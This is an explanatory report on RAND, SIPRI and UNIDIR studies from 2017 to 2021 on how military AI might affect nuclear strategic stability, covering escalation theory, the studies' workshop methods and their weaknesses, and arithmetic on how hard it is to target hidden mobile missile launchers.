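# Think-tank and UN studies of AI and strategic stability, 2017 to 2021

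## What strategic stability means and who studied AI's effect on it

Strategic stability is a condition in which rival states have no strong incentive to strike first, escalate a crisis or race to build arms. Strategists developed the idea during the Cold War to explain why two hostile superpowers with thousands of nuclear weapons might not use them, and what could change that. Between 2017 and 2021 a few research institutes asked whether military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) could affect strategic stability. Three bodies did most of this research, and their reports shaped a debate that governments are still having. They were the RAND Corporation, an American non-profit research organization with long ties to the US armed forces; the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI); and the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva.

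### Why nuclear peace came to rest on retaliation

No state can count on stopping a large nuclear missile attack, but a state can make sure that enough of its own weapons survive to devastate the attacker in return. These surviving weapons, such as missiles on submarines or mobile launchers, make up a second-strike force. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020) describes the result as a pillar of Cold War deterrence, because starting a nuclear war became irrational once each side could absorb a first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage. This is usually called mutual assured destruction.

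A state will therefore worry about anything that helps its rival find and destroy those surviving weapons. Strategists call attacks on nuclear weapons and their command systems counterforce. A rival may not intend to launch such an attack, but the threatened state cannot be sure, and in a crisis the suspicion alone gives the rival leverage.

Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, stress that both superpowers hoped to escape mutual assured destruction and never chose it as a strategy. Ronald Reagan asked scientists for a missile defence that would make nuclear weapons obsolete, and the Soviet Union built an elaborate civil defence programme. Mutual assured destruction also did little for America's allies. If Washington's only threat was all-out nuclear war, a Soviet invasion of western Europe would have forced it to choose between giving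 in and destroying itself. American planners therefore moved to a doctrine of assured retaliation, which made the threat easier to believe by scaling the response to the provocation.

Denis Healey, a British defence minister, observed that retaliation needed only five per cent credibility to deter the Russians but ninety-five per cent to reassure the Europeans. The United States built a huge arsenal partly to persuade its allies, and its size led Soviet leaders to suspect a plan to strike first. Because of this history, Geist and Lohn thought AI could do harm long before it made a nuclear war winnable. AI would only have to cast doubt on retaliation at some level of conflict, especially where credibility was already strained, as with certain American guarantees to allies.

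### Three kinds of stability

The term has many definitions, and governments do not always supply one. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2010 made strategic stability with Russia and China a goal without defining it concisely. Geist and Lohn divide the idea into three parts:

- First-strike stability: no state can attack out of the blue without expecting devastating retaliation.
- Crisis stability: a crisis does not itself push either side to escalate.
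- Arms-race stability: no side sees an exploitable military inequality that drives it to build more.

Boulanin and colleagues divide strategic stability into only two parts. They define crisis stability as the absence of any incentive to use nuclear weapons first, which also covers surprise attack. The finer division, which treats surprise attack separately, is more useful here because a measure that helps against surprise attack can be disastrous in a crisis.

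Under automatic retaliation, a state's missiles launch as soon as its sensors register a nuclear attack. An enemy planning a surprise strike then has nothing to gain by killing the state's leaders or cutting their communications, since the missiles will launch anyway. This is close to ideal for first-strike stability. But in conditions like those of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, leaders are under great pressure not to back down, and both sides move nuclear forces to send signals. A faulty sensor could then start a war, and nobody would be able to stop it. Geist and Lohn call automatic retaliation in such a crisis "a recipe for disaster". The Soviet Union reportedly considered a fully automatic system, nicknamed the Dead Hand, but settled for a version called Perimetr that kept a human in the decision to launch.

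Arms-race stability is a separate consideration, and even defensive systems can weaken it. A state that builds missile defence sees it as protection, but a rival may see it as cover for a first strike and respond with more or different missiles. Geist and Lohn point out that the pursuit of missile defence had this effect even when the technology was not viable. Military AI could have the same effect even if it never works as advertised.

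### How conflicts escalate

Much of the vocabulary of escalation in this field comes from an earlier RAND study, *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller and colleagues, 2008). The US Air Force commissioned it after a 2004 war game in which escalation ran out of control, surprising both players and controllers. The study defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant, and it distinguishes three mechanisms of escalation.

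In deliberate escalation, a state knowingly crosses a line because it expects to gain. For example, Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War hoping to strangle the British war economy.

In inadvertent escalation, one side acts deliberately but does not realize that the other will see the act as crossing a line. In 1950 United Nations forces drove into North Korea after expelling its army from the south. American leaders had dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. Beijing had tried to warn Washington and did not realize that Washington had missed the message. Chinese troops entered the war, which went on for two more years. Historians long assumed that the approach to the Yalu River, on China's border, provoked Beijing, but more recent work in Chinese records points to the 38th parallel, the old dividing line between the two Koreas, much further south.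 Scholars took decades to locate this threshold, so it is not surprising that generals missed it at the time.

Accidental escalation starts with an act nobody intended, such as a malfunction, a navigation error or an unauthorized launch. On 24 August 1940, a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

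Threats can deter deliberate escalation, but they do not prevent inadvertent escalation, because the government responsible does not know that it is escalating. That government needs better knowledge of its opponent's thresholds. Preventing accidents requires training, clear rules of engagement and firm control over one's own forces.

SIPRI's researchers use "inadvertent" more narrowly than Morgan and colleagues. They take the term from the political scientist Barry Posen, who used it to mean nuclear escalation as an unintended consequence of a decision to fight a conventional war. In the 1980s, Posen worried that NATO, in a conventional campaign against Soviet radars and submarines, might sink vessels that carried part of the Soviet deterrent. Moscow could then have concluded that it was about to lose its ability to retaliate, and fired while it still could. Boulanin and colleagues saw AI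 as a possible contributor to both inadvertent and accidental escalation.

### Machine learning and autonomy

All of these studies use "AI" loosely. Geist and Lohn say they use the term informally, to include pattern-recognition programs and other products of AI research that have little to do with imitating human intelligence. Boulanin and colleagues use it as a catch-all for techniques that let computers solve problems that previously required human thought. They consider only narrow AI, meaning programs built for particular tasks, and concentrate on two developments within it.

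Machine learning means building software by fitting it to data instead of writing its rules by hand. To build a program that picks out missile launchers in satellite photographs, an engineer trains it on a large number of labelled photographs, perhaps millions, until it finds statistical patterns that separate launchers from everything else. The program's quality is limited by its training data, which is a serious handicap in a field with few real examples. Engineers can also observe the program's inputs and outputs but struggle to follow the calculation in between, so they cannot easily predict how it will respond to something unlike its training examples.

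Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input once started. It does not require machine learning. Ballistic missiles, for example, have always used conventional automation to guide themselves to their targets after launch. Machine learning could extend autonomy to places too cluttered or changeable for rules written in advance.

UNIDIR researchers Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) distinguish autonomy from intelligence in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They describe autonomy as a system's freedom in how it achieves its goals, and intelligence as its ability to work out the best way of achieving them. Autonomy comes in degrees, and it does not grow automatically as machines improve, because people decide how much of it to grant. The degree of autonomy is therefore a policy choice, and states could in principle agree to limit it.

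### Why the studies came when they did

The subject predates the 2017 to 2021 studies. The superpowers began automating parts of their warning and command systems in the 1960s, and SIPRI published a book called *Arms and Artificial Intelligence* in 1987. Deep learning, a form of machine learning that uses many-layered networks of simple computing units, revived interest in the subject. A deep-learning program won a computer vision contest in 2012, and in 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's sister company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Governments took notice, and between 2017 and early 2018 at least 17 countries released a national AI strategy or made a major policy announcement on AI.

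Relations between the nuclear powers worsened over the same years. In November 2015 Russian television showed what purported to be a secret slide of Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would carry a huge warhead to the American coast. Geist and Lohn interpreted the drone as a sign of Russian anxiety about American missile defences and counterforce weapons, and as an early use of AI to strengthen a deterrent. Six states had nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and five of them regarded the Soviet Union as their main enemy. By 2018 nine states had them, and their rivalries overlapped. An American system for tracking a minor power's mobile missiles, for instance, could also alarm Russia and China.

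The arms control institutions best placed to deal with a new military technology were breaking down as AI arrived. In August 2019 the United States withdrew from the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, after years of deadlock over alleged Russian violations. New START, the remaining treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, was extended only days before it was due to lapse in early 2021.

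### The programmes and their mandates

RAND brought nuclear-security specialists and AI researchers together in three workshops in May and June 2017. In April 2018 it published the paper by Geist, a historian of Russia by training, and Lohn, an engineer. The paper was part of Security 2040, an initiative on threats two decades ahead, and gifts from RAND's supporters and the organization's operating income paid for it. In its announcement, *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), RAND played down doomsday machines controlled by AI and said the danger was that AI could encourage humans to take apocalyptic risks.

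SIPRI's project, "Mapping the impact of machine learning and autonomy on strategic stability", was larger. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation, funded it for two years. The researchers found the existing literature small, abstract and centred on the West, so they worked region by region. A volume of Euro-Atlantic essays appeared in May 2019, an East Asian one in October 2019 and a South Asian one in April 2020. When SIPRI announced the first volume, it promised a final report for late 2019. That report, *Artificial intelligence, strategic stability and nuclear risk*, came out in June 2020.

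Boulanin and colleagues found it hard to imagine AI alone triggering nuclear use, and considered political tension and poor communication at least as important. In *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, SIPRI's press release for their report, one of them, Petr Topychkanov, warned against both overestimating the danger and doing nothing about it.

RAND returned to the subject with *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. In it, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) asked what happens to deterrence, which has so far meant humans dissuading other humans, when machines take part in the decisions. They called the report exploratory and confined it to conventional crises and conflicts.

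UNIDIR had started before any of them, in 2013, and had a different purpose. Its papers largely served the expert meetings on lethal autonomous weapons that governments began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. UNIDIR (2021) lists a series that runs from the meaning of human control (2014) through accidents (2016), biased algorithms (2018) and predictability (2020) to flawed data (2021). Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and Microsoft supported the programme that produced the series.

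The treaty's scope largely explains why the series covers nuclear war so little. Negotiators were concerned with humanitarian harm in armed conflict, and their mandate did not extend to military AI's wider effects on peace between states. UNIDIR's work is therefore strong on how autonomous systems fail but has much less on what a nuclear-armed opponent might do next. According to UNIDIR's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2025), multilateral talks focused on autonomous weapons until recently, and the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the broader range of military uses only in late 2024.

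Besides these three, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published two reports on AI and security in the summer of 2018. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear warheads, also worked on AI and deterrence in this period. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran the crisis simulations for its *Algorithmic Stability* later, in early 2023.

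Between them, the studies of 2017 to 2021 describe six routes by which military AI might lead to escalation:

- AI could help a state find the hidden missiles and submarines on which its rival relies for retaliation.
- AI in early-warning systems could raise a false alarm, and automated launch procedures could leave no time to catch the error.
- Leaders in a crisis could follow bad advice from a decision-support system, software that analyses a situation or recommends action while a human formally decides.
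- Forces fighting at machine speed could outrun the people in charge of them, and opponents could misread what the machines' actions were meant to signal.
- Autonomous weapons could malfunction, or behave in ways their designers did not foresee.
- Fear of a rival's AI, whether or not the AI works, could drive a state to build more weapons or keep them on higher alert.

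## How the studies gathered their evidence

Most of the evidence for these six routes was expert opinion. RAND, SIPRI and UNIDIR each brought specialists together and asked them what military AI might lead to. The institutes also did their own research. RAND used an engineering model of attacks on mobile missiles, SIPRI searched published sources on the nuclear-armed states, and UNIDIR wrote technical introductions for diplomats. Expert discussion is a good way to find possible dangers and learn where specialists disagree, but it cannot show how likely a danger is, because nothing in the discussion can prove the experts wrong.

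### RAND's three workshops

RAND held its first workshop in Santa Monica on 1 May 2017. Many of the 16 participants were RAND's own researchers on nuclear weapons or AI. Geist and Lohn assumed that world politics in 2040 would be easier to predict than AI, so they started with politics and gave the group four scenarios:

- Resurgent Russia: New START collapses, and by the early 2030s Russia has a significant lead over the United States in strategic nuclear arms.
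- Rising China: China gradually expands its arsenal until it matches those of the United States and Russia.
- Successful limited use: Pakistan breaks the taboo on nuclear weapons by using short-range ones to make an invading Indian force withdraw.
- Regional nuclear war: a collapsing North Korean regime lashes out at South Korea, Japan and China and devastates the region.

Workshop participants filled in the details of each country's nuclear forces, sensors and command systems, then looked for uses of AI that might tempt those governments. They assumed that future weapons would resemble those already in development, because armed forces buy equipment slowly, even though AI can advance fast. They seemed to agree that AI would make a standoff more dangerous, but they also assumed that every destabilizing technology would have a stabilizing counter. All four scenarios began with a worsening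 rivalry or with nuclear use, and Geist and Lohn describe no comparison case in which relations stayed calm. The workshop could therefore identify tempting uses of AI but not measure how much danger AI added to situations that were already dangerous.

The second workshop took place in San Francisco on 25 May, with 19 participants. Seven said they worked in AI, five in national security, three in both and four in neither. They split into groups, which gave opposite answers when asked whether AI could find a rival's hidden missiles. The answers seem to have depended on the expertise in each group. One group, dominated by nuclear-security experts, concluded that AI could find them. Another included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one program learns to make fakes that another cannot tell from real examples. That group replied that most learning systems can be fooled,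 so a state could use such techniques to keep its launchers hidden.

Fifteen people attended the third workshop, in Arlington, Virginia, on 9 June. Eight worked on nuclear issues, five on AI (mostly AI policy) and two on military procurement. Some came from the US Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department. Geist and Lohn asked them how they would handle the problems raised at the first two workshops, so the third did not independently test whether those problems were real. The participants suggested countering an enemy that used AI to track missiles by attacking its sensors and communications rather than the AI. They reached no consensus on fooling the AI, possibly because most did not know the technical details. Most also doubted that governments could or should put AI under arms control, and many thought such control would require measures as extreme as interning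 AI researchers.

Geist and Lohn report that participants generally agreed that AI could upset nuclear stability by 2040, but disagreed on how or why, even within the same profession. The paper gives no probabilities and no count of how many people held each view. It does not name the participants because they spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which protects speakers' identities.

### Complacents, Alarmists and Subversionists

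Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions they heard into three camps. One camp, the Complacents, expected AI to make nuclear forces somewhat more efficient and transparent but otherwise to change little. They tended to care more about technology than strategy. They thought there was too little data to train a program for the hardest tasks, and that even in 2040 AI would not reliably tell a real missile launcher from a decoy. They also thought that deciding whether to escalate a war requires such broad understanding that a machine that did it better than people would have to be better than people at practically everything.

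Alarmists thought AI would expose weapons that survive by hiding, or upset the nuclear balance in some other way. Some wanted to keep algorithms out of all nuclear decision-making. A few participants had seen earlier attempts to automate related tasks, and remembered that the programs were inept and took little account of ethics or emotion. Much of the Alarmist case did not depend on AI working well, because a government that merely believed a rival could find its missiles might build more of them or fire first.

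The third camp, the Subversionists, concentrated on how an enemy could hack an AI system, corrupt its training data or feed it deceptive inputs. A state that is confident of fooling its rival's tracking system can trust its own missiles to survive, but it may also think it can get away with a first strike if it is confident of fooling the rival's warning system.

Calling the doubters "Complacent" assumes that the danger they dispute is real. Geist and Lohn acknowledge that the participants were probably more interested in AI safety than most people in their fields, so the Complacent view may have been under-represented. The scheme is still useful because it separates disagreements about how frightened leaders behave from technical ones, such as whether decoys will keep working, which engineers can investigate before a crisis.

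### SIPRI's workshops and survey

Boulanin and colleagues at SIPRI held workshops in Stockholm on the Euro-Atlantic region, in Beijing on East Asia, in Colombo on South Asia, and in New York on all three regions. At the workshops, AI experts met with scholars and practitioners of arms control, nuclear strategy and regional security. Participants came from countries including China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, but none came from North Korea.

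The main hypothesis was that military AI would affect stability differently across regions. Regional workshops were a sensible way to explore this idea, but they could not confirm it. Different people attended the workshops in Beijing and Colombo, so the discussions were bound to differ even if the hypothesis was wrong.

The researchers also surveyed official strategies, press releases, news reports and other published material on eight nuclear-armed states. They left out Israel, which neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. For each state, they asked whether AI was on the political agenda, what the government wanted from military AI, how able the country was to adopt it and how far its armed forces had done so.

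The researchers then compiled a table for each state on AI in its "nuclear deterrence architecture", a term that covered conventional drones and missile defences as well as nuclear weapons. They grouped the entries by function: early warning and intelligence gathering, command and control, precision strike, and other uses such as cyber operations and physical security. Each table recorded whether AI was in use, an example, the example's status (in development, in production or deployed) and what was known about the role of AI in it. The sources for the American table were largely the defence press, manufacturers' websites, government announcements and a report for Congress. For Pakistan, they were mainly a defence ministry catalogue and military press releases.

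These entries need careful reading. The researchers marked AI as in use in the X-47B, an experimental American naval drone, though the same table lists the drone as still in development. The AI they listed for one Pakistani cruise missile was a navigation system that compares the ground below with a stored map, which does not require machine learning. They also marked AI as in use in Pakistan's nuclear command system. A military press release had described that system as fully automated, but the researchers wrote elsewhere that the role of automation in it was unclear. Their entry for an American hypersonic missile drew on photographs of a bomber carrying a prototype, from which they could say only that machine learning might help guide the missile.

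The tables are therefore good evidence that nuclear-armed states wanted more automation, but weak evidence that machine learning had entered their nuclear forces. Boulanin and colleagues acknowledged that they found little official information on how any of the states would use AI in nuclear weapon systems, and warned that governments might exaggerate or play down their progress. Pakistan's official reports did not mention AI in connection with military equipment. To study North Korea, the researchers had to rely on Kim Jong Un's speeches and the activities of universities. The United States was among the most open states, and its armed forces were still using AI built on hand-written rules. The researchers offered only "informed speculation" about how AI would affect strategic stability.

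### UNIDIR's primers and exercises

In 2018 UNIDIR published a primer on AI and machine learning for non-technical readers, and its later studies examined how autonomous systems fail. Such papers can show that a kind of failure is possible, but not how often it would happen in a real weapon.

The institute also ran table-top exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined situation, including one on armed drones in November 2018. *Tabletop Exercise on Armed UAVs* (Herby 2018) describes how disarmament diplomats and military advisers played fictitious states and interpreted the use of drones differently at different points. A single game cannot show how common such differences are, but this one at least had several governments reacting to events.

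A much larger series followed between September 2020 and June 2021. *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand, 2021) reports that 198 experts from 75 countries took part in six regional exercises. Governments nominated some of them and UNIDIR invited the rest. There were participants from the United States, Russia, Britain, France and India, but none from the other four nuclear-armed states: China, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

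The organizers divided an attack into five steps: finding a target, fixing and tracking it, making the final legal and risk checks, engaging it and assessing the result. For each step the experts chose one of four degrees of human control:

- Full direct control: the operator controls the system throughout the task.
- Human in the loop: the machine performs the task but needs a person to approve specific actions.
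- Human on the loop: the machine acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene.
- Human off the loop: the machine acts without supervision.

They made these choices first in the abstract and then for four scenarios, all set in a land war between two states. The scenarios varied in whether the target could move, whether it contained people, whether its location was known and how much danger civilians faced. Technical experts judged what was feasible, military experts what was useful and lawyers what was legal.

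The experts reached no consensus, but most preferred options that kept a person involved. Few chose full direct control or full autonomy at every step. They were most willing to accept autonomy in finding and tracking targets, and in most scenarios they wanted the strictest control over the engagement itself. But when the target's location was known and civilians were in little or no danger, opinion on the engagement split almost evenly across the four options.

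Persi Paoli and colleagues concluded that weapons that carry out every step without human supervision are not feasible, desirable or legal. The exercises can't support so firm a conclusion, because the organizers used scores to start discussion rather than as statistics and did not choose the scenarios to represent warfare in general.

For strategic stability, the main weakness of the exercises is that they did not represent the opponent adequately. The scenarios gave no information about the opponent's capabilities or the wider military situation, which some of the experts considered essential, and there was no opposing team. The organizers also excluded decision-support systems, surveillance drones and cyber weapons. The results are informative about how much control experts want over a weapon, but they provide almost no evidence about whether using it would escalate a war. For instance,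 participants said that armed forces have no incentive to deploy a weapon they do not understand, but no exercise put them in the position of losing a war.

### Forecasts of AI progress

The studies also depended on guesses about AI itself. Participants in RAND's workshops disagreed about how far it would advance by 2040, and Geist and Lohn described four possible futures:

- Superintelligence: machines come to outmatch people completely, perhaps within hours or minutes of learning to improve themselves. Nuclear policy then hardly matters, because AI either saves humanity or destroys it.
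- Limited breakout: AI improves in a sudden jump, for example because a program rewrites itself until it reaches the limits of its hardware, but it remains worse than people in some respects.
- Continuous incremental progress: AI reaches a similar level through many small advances.
- Plateau: progress stalls once current techniques mature, perhaps because computer hardware stops improving.

Geist and Lohn considered incremental progress the most plausible reading of recent trends. They expected it to affect nuclear risk in much the same way as a limited breakout would, and wrote mainly about these two futures.

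By late 2026, AI progress showed no sign of a plateau. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. It also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. This somewhat resembles the self-improvement imagined in a limited breakout, although the gains have come over years. Continuous progress is the closest match of the four, but it has been faster than "incremental" suggests. Geist and Lohn thought it reasonable to expect that an AI might play parts of a military wargame better than people by 2040, which now looks cautious.

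SIPRI's and UNIDIR's expectations have proved less accurate. Boulanin and colleagues wrote that even optimistic researchers expected general-purpose AI to remain science fiction for the foreseeable future. Technical experts at UNIDIR's exercises considered a single AI that could transfer its learning from one task to another only an aspiration, and the organizers told participants to assume incremental progress over the next five to ten years. A single model can now write software, prove theorems and carry out tasks on the web. This weakens the Complacents' case insofar as it relied on AI staying narrow. Their point about data still holds, because a more capable AI still has no record of past nuclear wars to learn from. Geist and Lohn's picture of powerful but fallible AI also holds, because today's models make mistakes and methods for monitoring them are imperfect.

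### Criticisms of the evidence

The three institutes did not work separately, so their agreement counts for less. John Borrie, UNIDIR's research coordinator, contributed to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, the volume of Euro-Atlantic essays that Boulanin edited for SIPRI in 2019. So did two UN disarmament officials and a vice-president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Persi Paoli had been an associate director at RAND Europe before he moved to UNIDIR. Boulanin and colleagues named Geist and Lohn's paper as one of only a few notable studies on the subject, and Horowitz (2026), another contributor to the SIPRI volume, still cites it. Such ties are normal in a small field, but they mean that an idea found in three reports may have come from a single source.

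Press coverage could make the experts sound more united than they were. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War*, an April 2018 news report on the RAND paper, explained how AI might expose hidden missiles or mislead commanders but did not mention the participants who expected AI to change little.

In *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield*, Davis (2019), a senior fellow at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, complained of "near-hysteria" over AI and blamed it on a vague understanding of the technologies. Davis wrote that people in national security had no common language for discussing AI, used the term as loosely as "cyber", and had little idea of when each technology might become militarily important. Most AI at the time was pattern-recognition software, which in business and science improved existing systems more than it overturned them. SIPRI's tables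 support the complaint about language, since they list map-matching missiles under the same heading as machine learning for drone video.

Davis also doubted that AI would change the logic of deterrence. Even if AI improved the odds of destroying nearly all of a rival's weapons, the few that survived could still cause a catastrophe. Rivals would soon acquire similar technology, and competition that preserves a balance of power can be stabilizing.

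Yet Davis described many of the same dangers as the other studies, including corrupted data, strikes on the wrong targets and cyberattacks that could push a state to use its nuclear weapons before it lost them. He also worried about the speed of decisions. On 19 October 1962, three days into the Cuban missile crisis, General Curtis LeMay urged President Kennedy to take direct military action. Diplomacy ended the crisis ten days later, and Davis thought faster decisions might have led to a different outcome. He objected to imprecise talk about AI but accepted that AI could contribute to escalation. He relied on expert judgement as heavily as the other studies did.

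In defence of these methods, nobody has data on how a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states begins, because there has never been one. Geist and Lohn noted that this makes it hard to train AI and also limits human judgement, which must include that of the experts in their workshops. They said they could not predict which of their scenarios would come about, if any, and hoped only to begin a discussion. Wong, Yurchak and colleagues likewise called their 2020 RAND report exploratory, so it would be unfair to fault either paper for not proving its conclusions.

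But this defence covers only the largest question, whether AI makes nuclear war more likely. The answer depends on many smaller claims that researchers can test in peacetime, such as whether decoys fool an image-recognition program or whether officers follow bad advice from a machine. Experiments can also study psychology and organizational behaviour, which *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues will shape AI's effect on nuclear risk more than the technology will. The RAND workshops of 2017 and SIPRI's project produced hypotheses of this kind but did not test them. A later SIPRI paper, *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, still poses as a fundamental question whether military AI outside nuclear weapon systems introduces new risks. RAND's wargame for its 2020 report and the CSIS simulations of 2023 took a step towards testing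 by putting people through an imagined crisis and observing what they did.

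## Using AI to find hidden missiles and submarines

Of the six routes to escalation, the hunt for a rival's hidden weapons is the easiest to check with arithmetic, because much of it depends on how far a truck can drive or how well sound carries under water. In the late 1980s, an American research project, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, was already trying to use AI against the Soviet Union's mobile missiles. Geist and Lohn write that the project planned for programs built from hand-written rules to turn reconnaissance data into nuclear targeting plans, which B-2 bomber crews would carry out. AI was not good enough for such work in the twentieth century, but Geist and Lohn thought newer techniques such as deep learning might be.

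### Why states hide their missiles

A state can protect its missiles from a first strike by putting them in reinforced silos, hiding them, or building more than an enemy can destroy. Silos have become much less safe. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) compares the accuracy of American missiles in 1985 and 2017. According to the summary in *Article Review 88* (Ludvik, 2017), in 1985 about a quarter of the land-based missiles and nearly all the submarine-launched ones would have exploded too far from a silo to destroy it. By 2017 none would have missed, although some would still have failed in flight.

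The United States, Russia and China put nuclear weapons on submarines, and Russia and China also rely heavily on missiles carried by large trucks. These submarines and trucks are safe only while the enemy does not know where they are, because a truck has no concrete to protect it and a submarine is close to defenceless once located.

### From sensor to strike

To disarm a rival that hides its weapons, an attacker has to complete a chain of tasks, and AI helps with some of them more than others.

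Finding a hidden missile or submarine begins with sensors, such as radar satellites, cameras on drones and underwater microphones. AI cannot find a launcher that no sensor has observed, though it can steer drones to places where people would not think to look or could not afford to. The attacker then has to combine the data from all the sensors into one picture, which engineers call fusion. If a satellite detects a large vehicle at noon and a drone detects one nearby ten minutes later, a person or a program has to decide whether they are the same vehicle.

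The attacker must next recognise the target, telling a missile launcher from a fuel tanker or an inflatable decoy. Machine learning has improved most obviously at this kind of task. The attacker must also track every launcher in the force at once as they drive through forests and tunnels. If a system has a 95 per cent chance of locating any one launcher at a given moment, and its failures are independent, it would locate all of a force of 20 launchers only 36 per cent of the time.

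Finally, the attacker has to hit each launcher before it drives away or fires. Geist and Lohn judged in 2018 that recognition, fusion and signal processing were all still "forbiddingly difficult". But the defender does not know how much progress the attacker has made, and may start to fear for its retaliatory force well before the attacker can complete every step.

### How many warheads it takes to destroy one launcher

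For the strike itself, Geist and Lohn could draw on a model by two RAND researchers, Brien Alkire and Jim Powers, who had calculated how many weapons an attacker would need to be confident of destroying one mobile launcher. The calculation accounted for the limits of sensors and image processing, and for each weapon's speed and destructive radius.

Even if the attacker knows exactly where the launcher is, the launcher can move while the weapon is in flight. An attacker firing Trident II missiles from a submarine ten minutes away would need three 475-kiloton W88 warheads for each launcher, or five 100-kiloton W76s. Each W88 has about 30 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. One or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby could destroy the launcher. If the flight took only a few minutes, even conventional weapons might be enough.

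RAND had not published the model, so outsiders could not check its assumptions about the launcher's speed or how much blast the launcher could survive. The simple geometric illustration below, which is separate from RAND's calculation, gives a similar result.

Suppose a launcher can drive at 30 km/h in any direction. After ten minutes it could be anywhere within 5 km of where the attacker last saw it, an area of about 79 square kilometres. To be sure of destroying it, the attacker has to cover that whole circle with smaller circles of destruction. Mathematicians have worked out how large the smaller circles must be:

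| Number of equal weapons | Radius each needs, as a share of the search radius | After 10 minutes (5 km) | After 5 minutes (2.5 km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 5.0 km | 2.5 km |
| 3 | 0.87 | 4.3 km | 2.2 km |
| 4 | 0.71 | 3.5 km | 1.8 km |
| 5 | 0.61 | 3.0 km | 1.5 km |

Halving the time from ten minutes to five halves the radius of the search area and cuts the area to a quarter, about 20 square kilometres. One weapon that destroys launchers within 3.1 km could then cover the whole area, whereas five would be needed after ten minutes. This is why cruise missiles fired from nearby do so well in RAND's results. Geometry alone cannot explain RAND's figure of "one or two" cruise missiles, because two equal circles can never cover a larger one. The figure may also reflect the chance that a weapon fails.

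Against a force of 100 launchers, an attacker would need 300 W88 or 500 W76 warheads. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, and the attacker would also have to hit silos, airfields and submarine bases.

### What better AI can and cannot change

AI can reduce the time between seeing a launcher and firing at it. If analysts took ten minutes to confirm a sighting and the missile took another ten to arrive, a launcher moving at 30 km/h could be anywhere within 10 km of where it was seen. Instant analysis would cut that distance to 5 km, but better analysis could not reduce it further because the missile would still take ten minutes to arrive.

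The attacker could also send the missile new coordinates during its flight, which would leave the launcher less time to move between the last update and the missile's arrival. Or the missile could search for the launcher as it arrives. Geist and Lohn thought AI might improve this last stage too, but that a weapon would need extremely sophisticated guidance to substantially reduce the number of warheads needed. They thought engineers were less likely to overcome this limit by 2040 than some of the limits on image processing.

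An attacker that wants to use only a few weapons, or conventional ones, has to base them near the launchers it is targeting, and any state watching its borders would notice.

### Why a system that nearly works may be worse than one that works

Geist and Lohn suggested that a system for tracking launchers might be more dangerous when it works "just well enough to feed uncertainty" than when it works completely.

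If an AI system for finding hidden missiles and submarines were useless, the defender would have no reason to fear it. If it were perfect, and both sides knew it, the defender could no longer retaliate and might give way in a crisis. If it were somewhere in between, the defender would still have weapons that could get through now but reason to doubt that it would have them tomorrow, so it would be tempted to fire early. The attacker would also feel pressure to act quickly, because even with its forces in place nearby, it would have only minutes to strike each time an opportunity arose.

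The ability to find hidden missiles is more dangerous when conventional weapons can destroy them, because a threat to use such weapons is more believable than a nuclear threat. Geist and Lohn described three ways such a threat could lead to nuclear war: the defender might fire its missiles before losing them, it might retaliate after a strike that failed to destroy them all, or the crisis might lead to an accidental launch. Participants in the RAND workshops agreed that the riskiest time would be just after AI made a new capability possible, when errors and misunderstandings were most likely.

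This argument is about how frightened leaders behave, and RAND's model cannot test it. A perfect system would not be safe either, because it would remove the main reason not to attack. On the other side of the debate, Mazarr, Rhoades and colleagues concluded in *Disrupting Deterrence* (2022), a later RAND study for the US Air Force, that marginal improvements in a capability rarely if ever decide whether deterrence fails. They were more concerned about several technologies working together, such as drones, automation and the manipulation of information. Tracking launchers would itself require such a combination.

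A state that fears its hidden weapons could be found may also change how it uses AI elsewhere. Horowitz argues that the less confident nuclear-armed states are in their ability to retaliate, the more likely they are to adopt AI in ways that could let a conflict escalate at machine speed. If so, a tracking system could be dangerous even if it were never used to guide a strike.

### Keeping strike weapons at a distance

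Geist and Lohn proposed a verified agreement between states not to base weapons suited to a disarming strike within a certain distance of each other's mobile launchers. A longer flight time would give the launchers more time to move. A cruise missile flying at 900 km/h covers 150 km in ten minutes. If a treaty kept such missiles 300 km away, a launcher would have 20 minutes to move, and the attacker would have four times the area to cover.

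An agreement of this kind is easier to verify than limits on AI, because inspectors can count aircraft and missile launchers but cannot easily tell what a piece of software is for. Some workshop participants similarly thought that states could monitor sensor platforms even if they could not control the AI behind them.

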